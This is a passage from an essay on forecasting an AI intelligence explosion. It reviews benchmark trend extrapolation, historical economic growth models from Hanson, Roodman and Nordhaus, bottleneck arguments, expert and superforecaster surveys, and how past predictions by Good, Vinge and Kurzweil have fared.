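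Small differences in the doubling time lead to larger differences in forecast dates further ahead. Starting from 14 hours in February 2026, a doubling every 131 days brings the horizon to a working month, about 167 hours, by the middle of 2027. A doubling every seven months takes until early 2028. The horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2028 at the faster rate and in spring 2030 at the slower one. Kurzweil extended his curves by 40 years, which left far more room for this kind of error.

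Extrapolation is much worse at showing why the line rises, and the case for an intelligence explosion depends on the cause. Todd lists four explanations for the apparent jump with Mythos: chance, an unusually large increase in training computation, AI learning general skills that help with tasks of every length, and AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. All four produce the same upward step on a graph, but only the last would be the start of a feedback loop. Todd found the first two most plausible but couldn't rule out the others.

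Rising inputs can explain the ordinary trend quite well without a self-sustaining loop. According to the figures used in the models of the feedback loop, training computation has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year and software efficiency by a factor of about 3, and each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. If a doubling of computation adds as much, the two together should raise the index by about 16 points a year, compared with the observed rise of 14.

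A straight line doesn't refute a loop either. AI may already be producing part of the threefold gain in software, and its contribution could be growing while improvements become harder to find. If the two effects roughly cancelled, the line would stay straight. Most models predict a straight line until the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

Much of the growth in computation comes from increased spending. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year, so 4.2-fold annual growth requires developers to spend nearly three times as much each year or train for longer. They can't keep that up for long. A budget of $1 billion that tripled every year would reach $59 trillion after ten years, about half of the world's annual output. Kurzweil's double exponential had the same weakness, since it also required exponential growth in spending.

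A slowdown in spending would therefore be a good test of whether AI research has become self-sustaining. If it has, progress should continue at the old rate or speed up after budgets and chip supplies level off. Progress should slow if the trend depended on rising spending. Nobody can run this test yet because developers are still buying more chips every year, so METR had to use internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic.

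## The record of economic growth

A self-sustaining rise in machine intelligence should eventually raise economic output, and records of output go back much further than any AI test. Some economists have searched these records for past accelerations large enough to make another plausible. Others have looked for signs that a new acceleration has already started.

### Three eras and two jumps

In June 2008, the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky that year, made the historical case for a singularity in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He divided the human past into three eras, in each of which the economy had a roughly steady doubling time.

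| Era | Output doubled about every | Doublings | Compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 so far | 60 times as fast |

Nobody knows how much foragers produced, so Hanson used their population, which rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The farming figure comes from estimates of world output by Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley. For recent decades Hanson used figures from Angus Maddison, another economic historian, which show fairly steady growth from 1950 to 2003, with no visible effect from any single technology, including the computer.

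Hanson wrote that if the next jump resembled the last two, the world economy would soon double every week to month. But dividing his 15-year doubling time by speedups of 60 and 250 gives a range of three weeks to three months. The week-to-month range fits an earlier technical paper. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) estimated that industry's underlying doubling time was 6.3 years and that the world was still moving from farming's growth rate to that one. Dividing 6.3 years by the same two numbers gives 9 to 38 days.

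That estimate has not held up well so far. The model put the midpoint of the transition in 2020, when it implies growth of about 5.5% a year. The world economy takes about 20 years to double, which is growth of about 3.5% a year.

A second model in the same paper fitted the data almost equally well, but it needed an extra era between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Adding that era makes the past jumps vary much more in size, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which would be extraordinarily fast but would still leave governments time to respond. Hanson preferred the first model, but when he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the second predicted 35-fold growth in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the first predicted 22-fold.

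The estimate of the next jump in growth is therefore based on only two past jumps. Hanson added a third by comparing the growth of the forager economy with that of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, but brain size isn't economic output. His date of about 2075 for the next transition also relies on the brain data, which include 16 doublings before humans appeared. Based on the human eras alone, the transition should already have happened.

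The data are also very sparse. Hanson's series has 54 points for two million years. DeLong had estimated ancient output from population estimates, and his figures for before 10,000 BC came from a single 1960 article. Hanson replaced them with two estimates based largely on genetics. One was half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which he dated to 750,000 BC. The doubling time for foragers and the 250-fold jump calculated from it therefore depend on about three numbers.

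Hanson thought it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the ones we can see. On his blog, he complained that the magazine had made his opening too bold. He had written in his last draft that such a discontinuity "may" come, and the magazine changed this to say that he expected it.

### Workers that factories can make

Hanson considered what could make an economy double in a month, since the historical pattern doesn't explain this. He first ruled out a breakthrough in a single industry, because repeated improvements to one part of a system bring diminishing gains to the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which then made up less than a tenth of American output. Wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour would affect the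 whole economy at once.

His candidate was whole brain emulation. He thought researchers were more likely to copy a brain within a century than to understand a mind well enough to design one. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands. Factories could then mass-produce skilled labour, the one input that has always been scarce.

Machines had been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive growth, so Hanson had to explain why the next machines would be different. Machines *substitute* for people in the tasks they take over, but they also *complement* people by making the remaining tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars put stable hands out of work but raised the pay of the engineers who designed cars. Up to 2008, machines had generally complemented people more than they had substituted for them.

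Hanson compared tasks to a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground, and machines to a rising sea. The sea usually covers a little more of the shore each year, but if it reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods a huge area. He expected emulations to have this effect because they would be about as good as people at nearly everything, so a modest fall in their price would make them cheaper than people for most jobs at once.

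Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one, and this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And as the economy spent more on computers, computers would improve faster. Like Bostrom's argument about copying uploads, this argument doesn't require a machine more intelligent than a person.

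Most humans would not prosper by working in this economy. If machines could do every task, wages would fall below what a person needs to live on, while people who owned land or machine businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. The emulations would fare even worse, because their numbers would grow faster than output and each would earn barely enough to rent a tiny body and a few watts of power.

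AI has not arrived by this route, which weakens the case for a sudden jump. The jump Hanson described required machines with the same mix of strengths as people. Today's systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so they are taking over tasks unevenly, starting with programming and mathematics. His point that labour becomes something a factory can make still applies to any AI that can do a whole job.

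### Separate eras or one curve

The same history can also be read as a single curve that has kept getting steeper. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, presumably choosing the day as a joke. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a serious version, in which growth rises in proportion to the size of the human economy. More people have more ideas, and for most of history better ideas led to more people.

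In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied this approach to world output since 10,000 BC. He began with 4 million people living on $400 a year each and added random shocks to account for events such as plagues and wars. Simulated histories from his fitted model resemble the real one, and when he ran the model forward from 2019, half of the simulations reached infinite output by 2047.

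He traced the result to ordinary growth theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In one generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. If people keep investing the same share of output, they next add four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from two to six and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. Textbook models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society becomes.

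Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model stops working somewhere, not as a prediction. In one variant, growth used up natural resources and the explosion turned into a collapse. He also found that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations based on earlier data, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break, and that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model's projections. By 2026 his curve implies growth of 8 or 9% a year, more than twice the usual rate.

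Hanson had also tried a hyperbola, but its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his model of separate eras, and it reached infinity in 2004. Roodman used data that began much later, allowed for shocks, and found that a curve of the same family fits very well. Since two careful people reached such different conclusions from overlapping data, the data are not enough to settle the question.

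*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) found "very little empirical support" for a long hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel thought a single change around the industrial revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. According to the paper, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

An error in one population estimate can reverse the apparent trend in growth. If world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,130 in the second, so growth sped up, as a hyperbola requires. If the figure for the year 1 should be 50% higher, the doubling time instead rose from about 1,670 years to 2,030, so growth slowed down.

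A commenter on Garfinkel's post made the good point that throwing out the bad data removes evidence for the curve without adding any for separate eras. A model with several eras should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers, yet it describes the period since 1500, where the data are best, rather badly. Another reader found the separate eras more believable because they come with concrete stories, such as the invention of farming. The first commenter answered that the industrial revolution has too many such stories.

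The choice between these readings makes limited difference to a forecast, because none of them gives a reliable date. The single curve implies a date, but growth has already fallen well behind it. Separate eras allow for another jump but don't indicate when it would come. If the industrial revolution was a one-off, history gives no particular reason to expect another jump. On any reading, though, growth has at least once risen far above anything people had seen before, so a forecast can't be dismissed merely because it predicts unprecedented growth.

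### Six tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) asked what an economy would look like as it approached a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The outcome depends on how easily information capital can replace labour. If replacing labour is easy (an elasticity of substitution above 1), businesses shift towards information capital as it gets cheaper, its share of income rises, and growth accelerates without limit. If replacing labour is hard, better computers eventually stop affecting growth.

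In his main simulation, capital became 10% more productive every year and the elasticity was 1.25. Growth stayed moderate for decades, then became too fast to fit on the chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero. He then checked American data for six signs of this process.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of a singularity | What he found | Verdict |
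|---|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth | Speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | No |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes, but a century away |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising | Yes, but over a century away |
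| Unmeasured gains from computers, which should appear as productivity growth in other industries | Widespread | Not widespread | No |

The "century" in two of the rows comes from extending the trends until capital receives 80% of the total or information makes up 80% of the total. In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year at about that point.

These tests are sensible. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the paper set a good standard, though its model was far from the only possible one, and invited readers to find one that fitted the data better. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

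A more specific weakness is that the model describes a slow build-up in which computers get steadily cheaper and nothing else changes. If AI went from helping with a job to doing all of it, the elasticity would jump, and nobody could predict the jump from earlier data. The tests are therefore good evidence that no singularity was building up gradually by 2014, but much weaker evidence about a sudden change like Hanson's flooded plateau.

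Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* still uses Nordhaus's tests, with fixed rules for how strong a change in an indicator must be before it counts as evidence of a takeoff. The lab follows several indicators because any single one could be misleading, and it warns that even positive signs on all of them would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

### Slow sectors and falling prices

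Economists had a reason to doubt the Singularity long before these tests. In the 1960s William Baumol noticed that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up more and more of an economy, because their products become relatively expensive. Farming, the standard example of the reverse, became so productive that it now accounts for only a few per cent of output in rich countries, and further improvements barely affect the total. If machines made thinking similarly productive, it could also shrink as a share of output, and further improvements in it could then add little to growth.

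In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) noted that Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book took by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. He argued that computing was advancing rapidly but that progress outside that narrow sector had become very slow. He took only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law seriously, and asked how a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would affect the rest of the economy.

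His answer depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which measures how much more computing people buy when the price falls. If the price halves ten times and the elasticity is 1.2, spending on computing quadruples, and an increasing share of the economy grows at the speed of Moore's law. With an elasticity of 0.8, the same fall in price cuts spending by three-quarters, so computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy grows as before. Growth stays near its familiar 3% only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He judged the true figure to be slightly above 1 and was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he would not rule out unprecedented growth.

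Nordhaus also ran a version of this test on 89 kinds of American consumer spending since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year. Information products were an exception, gaining share as their prices fell.

In October 2026 Quiggin republished his review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He had rediscovered it with the help of an AI, and thought it had anticipated nearly all the claims in the current debate. The subtitle is an overstatement, because the review's best argument is about spending, not what machines can do, and would apply even if superhuman AI arrived next year.

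A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin asked whether demand for AI, which is rising fast while the price of using it falls fast, is rising fast enough to pay for the data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, he wrote, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, a few fields such as coding and mathematics will change radically, most others will not, and investors will lose most of their money. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but said nobody could be sure.

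Charles Jones, whose growth model many AI researchers have adapted, has put numbers on the bottleneck. In one illustration that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, and total output rises by only 19%. A standard formula shows how such a small figure can arise. If AI does its share of the work without any limit, output is multiplied by

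(1 − share)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between the work AI does and everything else. With a share of one half, the result is 1.19 if σ is 0.2, but 2 if σ is 0.5. So the 19% is an assumption about σ as much as a finding about AI. Jones presents it as purely illustrative.

### When machines replace all labour

The bottleneck argument holds only if there is some work that AI can't do. If machines can do every kind of work, including caring for the sick and building the next machine, no slow sector remains to hold back the rest. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively, because more capital produces more output, which can be invested in more capital.

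In today's economy that loop is weak, because extra machines need workers to run them. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the amount of capital raises output by only about 26%. If machines also did the workers' jobs, doubling the number of machines would double output.

This does not produce an explosion by itself. Suppose an economy's machines are worth three years of output and people invest a quarter of output in new ones. The stock of machines and output then both grow by about 8% a year, ignoring wear. Growth explodes only if the machines also get cheaper or better. If their cost halves, the same investment raises growth to 17% a year, and if it halves again, to 33%. The outcome therefore depends on whether technology keeps improving, and so on how strong the research feedback loop is.

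Leaving even a small share of tasks unautomated can also block the loop. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that an economy can settle into steady growth, with capital receiving well under 100% of income, even when automation is nearly complete. The same effect can prevent an explosion if AI automates most research but not all of it. In these models, automating the remaining tasks can turn ordinary growth into infinite growth.

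Physical resources might limit growth even with no human workers. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, the historian Ian Morris points out that even 3.5% growth for another century would make the economy about 30 times larger, and that the resources we now use could not support an economy that size. Nordhaus was less worried. He calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of ten trillion since the 1940s. But nobody has made comparable savings in growing wheat or smelting steel.

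### Growth so far, and the forecasts

Official figures show no explosion in economic growth. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.7% in the fourth, according to government estimates reported in Liberty Nation's *Is AI keeping the GDP alive*. Spending on AI provided nearly all of the growth in the fourth quarter, when a government shutdown held output down. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone does useful work with it, so this growth is evidence of a construction boom more than of productive machines.

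Analysts disagree about how much AI has raised productivity. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients early in 2026 that AI was making "a large contribution", Fortune (2026) reported, because output in information and communications had risen while employment there fell. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* was more doubtful. People used generative AI in only 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025. Even if it had doubled their productivity in those hours, the result would have been a one-time gain in total output of less than 6%. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and their use has presumably grown, so the figure is better evidence of why the boom hadn't arrived than of whether it will.

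Investors are betting on a boom. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter reason that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. They estimate that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending. In their model, average growth rises from 2% to 7% a year, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. These estimates reflect what the firms must believe for their spending to make sense, and firms' beliefs about the future have been wrong before.

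The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they expect much less economic growth than people in the AI industry do. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) includes several of the industry's forecasts.

| Who | Annual growth | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | No date |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, essayist | 30% or more | The decade from 2024 |
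| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 100%, in some years | The 2030s |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% as a reasonable baseline | The next 10 to 15 years |
| Jones | Modest effects from AI | For a decade or two |

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

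They accept that theory allows double-digit growth, but argue that it needs five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to things it can't make.
- Buyers exist for all the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

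The second condition repeats Baumol's point and is probably the hardest to meet, since people who become richer can always spend the extra money on land, live company or a human nurse. The list is a little too strict, though. Growth might rise from 2% to 10% without every condition being met in full, and an intelligence explosion could meet the fifth condition years before the first.

The two economists have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If growth reached 12%, they could still win that bet but would be wrong about double digits.

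## Expert surveys and the fate of dated predictions

Moll and Imas bet on a sceptical forecast with a specific number and deadline, so it will be clear by early 2034 whether they were right. Most experts have only given opinions, usually on a questionnaire. Those opinions are useful evidence if experts know something that the models and graphs leave out, and enough old predictions have passed their dates to check whether they do.

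### Small polls of interested people

Two polls from around 2007 gave opposite impressions of how soon AI would match human intelligence. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of a handpicked group of academic AI researchers said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they would never do it. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and most of his 888 respondents expected it within half a century. Most of the researchers did not work on general intelligence, and Klein's respondents had all chosen to take a futurist's survey.

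Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) describe both polls in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* and add their own. In March 2009 they questioned 21 people at a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly another name for human-level AI. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and one was a software patent attorney. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the respondents' median dates for a machine that passes a Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person: a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

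The 2040 date may well prove too late, since language models can already pass short versions of the test. But the respondents were badly wrong about how progress would come. Most did not think an extra $100 billion a year in funding would help much, and they moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine it. (Because of a typo, some read $1 billion.) Several thought so much money would slow research down by turning scholars into administrators. Many expected the breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated theorists. Companies now spend several times $100 billion every year, and much of the progress has come from the chips they bought. If a forecaster's date turns out roughly right but the reasons for it were wrong, that is little reason to trust the next one.

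Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports a median of 2050 from another small, self-selected conference audience. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried to reach beyond such audiences by polling four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* puts the combined median for an even chance of such a machine at 2040. The median was also 2040 for the AGI conference group, but 2050 for the most-cited researchers.

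Coefficient Giving considers the most-cited group the only sample from these early surveys that consisted mainly of AI scientists, was not dominated by people already devoted to human-level AI, and was selected by an objective rule. But only 29 people in that group (29%) replied.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, also asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, which bears more directly on an intelligence explosion. The combined median was only a 10% chance within two years, but 75% within 30 years. The most-cited researchers gave lower median estimates of 5% and 50%.

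### Asking thousands of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with those of the first, in 2016. Respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's.

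| Survey | Who answered | What they dated | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | A conference audience | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, with 31% replying | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
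| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | The same | 2029 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six publication venues | The same | 2027 | 2047 |

The date for an even chance moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years over the next fourteen months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The larger sample of 2023 doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest.

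Researchers in the surveys also rated how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was roughly that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer was "even chance" (41 to 60%) in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

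That result is striking because the AAAI panel had doubted the idea in 2009, but the wording makes it hard to interpret. The argument is only that the loop *could* have this effect, so someone who thinks the mechanism is sound but will probably stall could reasonably call the argument correct. The argument also concerns technology in general, so a researcher who expects AI to advance much faster than laboratories and factories could reasonably reject it.

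On two clearer follow-up questions, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians in both 2022 and 2023 were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. The 10% figure matches Müller and Bostrom's combined sample a decade earlier. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability.

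### How wording moves a date by decades

Some of the 2023 respondents answered a different version of the main question, estimating when machines will be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave an even chance of this happening by 2116 for occupations and by 2047 for tasks, although the two dates should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks.

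Nobody knows why the two questions drew such different answers. Respondents who got the occupation question first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing particular people at work may have made full automation seem further off. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it is hard to see how that could explain a gap of seventy years.

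The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents chose a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half chose a probability for each of several years. For the question about tasks, the first method gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much progress their own area had made towards human level since they joined it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 years. Researchers from the same population, surveyed in the same month, therefore gave answers that implied anywhere from 17 to 93 years.

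These numbers are too uncertain to support a particular decade. Changes between survey waves with identical wording are more informative, because the wording affects both results. The shift from 2060 to 2047 therefore probably reflects a real change in expert opinion.

Selection bias is a smaller worry in these surveys than in the early polls. AI Impacts reports that only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, but Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. They also warn that the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. Building a better image classifier teaches a researcher little about how fast companies will buy chips, and researchers rarely learn how their ten-year forecasts turned out.

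In the newest wave, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate.

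### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get around this weakness by surveying both AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. It has collected regular forecasts from both groups since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

The institute misreported one early result. It had described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI would outdo any software engineer, develop new cancer cures by itself and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that this scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain that progress would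 be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's AGI forecast from April and May 2026. The forecast concerns a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

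But the 2050 date assumes that it happens this century. If the chance of that is 80%, the unconditional chance is only 40% by 2050 and 60% by the conditional 75th-percentile date, so it reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate, because medians from different questions can't be combined exactly. The superforecasters gave a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047.

On average, the same experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Their chance of AGI by then, calculated the same way, was lower, at about 20%. Some of them evidently think AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

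The study most relevant to an intelligence explosion is a small pilot that the institute ran with METR. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR measured progress in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

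Participants then imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, reaching 20.5%. The two groups had therefore disagreed mostly about how capable AI would become, and much less about the consequences. Supposing that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters still doubted it.

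The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' median probabilities for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, were above 18%, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The exact percentages mean little because there were only eighteen participants, some of whom seem to have understood the definitions differently. Even so, the pilot separates faster AI research from a transformed world, which the AI Impacts question had combined.

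### How recent forecasts have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on long-term risks, with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall on those questions.

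AI was an exception. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Knowing the field helped here, but the experts' estimates were still far too low.

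Forecasters later made the same mistake. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

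Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The boldest quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a difficult programming test by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd.

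There are exceptions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people interested in AI forecasting were about right on benchmarks overall but underestimated revenue in a 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse. They were slightly too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, predicting 88% when the best result was 81%. Todd also finds that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

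### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The best-known dates come from individuals. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this one failure is weak evidence about his judgement, because someone who gives predictions a 60% chance should be wrong four times in ten.

Vinge's 1993 essay opened with the claim that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, but the claim is hard to score because the means arguably existed by then if today's methods eventually lead to superintelligence. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is easier to check. It did not arrive before 2005, though few people would have predicted otherwise, and 2030 is still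 four years away.

Kurzweil made far more checkable predictions, describing life in 2009 and 2019 in detail in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct and only three as wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the predictions independently, and they found only about half of them right. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of the predictions plainly false.

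Part of the disagreement is probably about how to treat technology that exists but is little used. For example, Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to dictate most of their text to computers. Dictation software was on sale by then, but nearly everyone typed.

Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 now look more premature than foolish. He expected people to have conversations and even relationships with simulated personalities, which was rare in 2019 but is common in 2026. He also expected keyboards to be rare and displays in glasses or contact lenses to be routine, and neither has happened. His record therefore doesn't justify trusting his exact dates, but it also doesn't show that he was wrong about where AI was going.

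Kurzweil's two remaining important predictions are human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, a date he reached by extending the trend in the price of computing. A formal bet covers part of the first. In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed that Kurzweil would win if a computer passed a strict Turing test by 2029. Judges would interview each candidate for two hours, which makes the test much harder to pass than one where a computer only has to fool a stranger for five minutes.

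### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in enough detail for readers to check it every few months. In its scenario, AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

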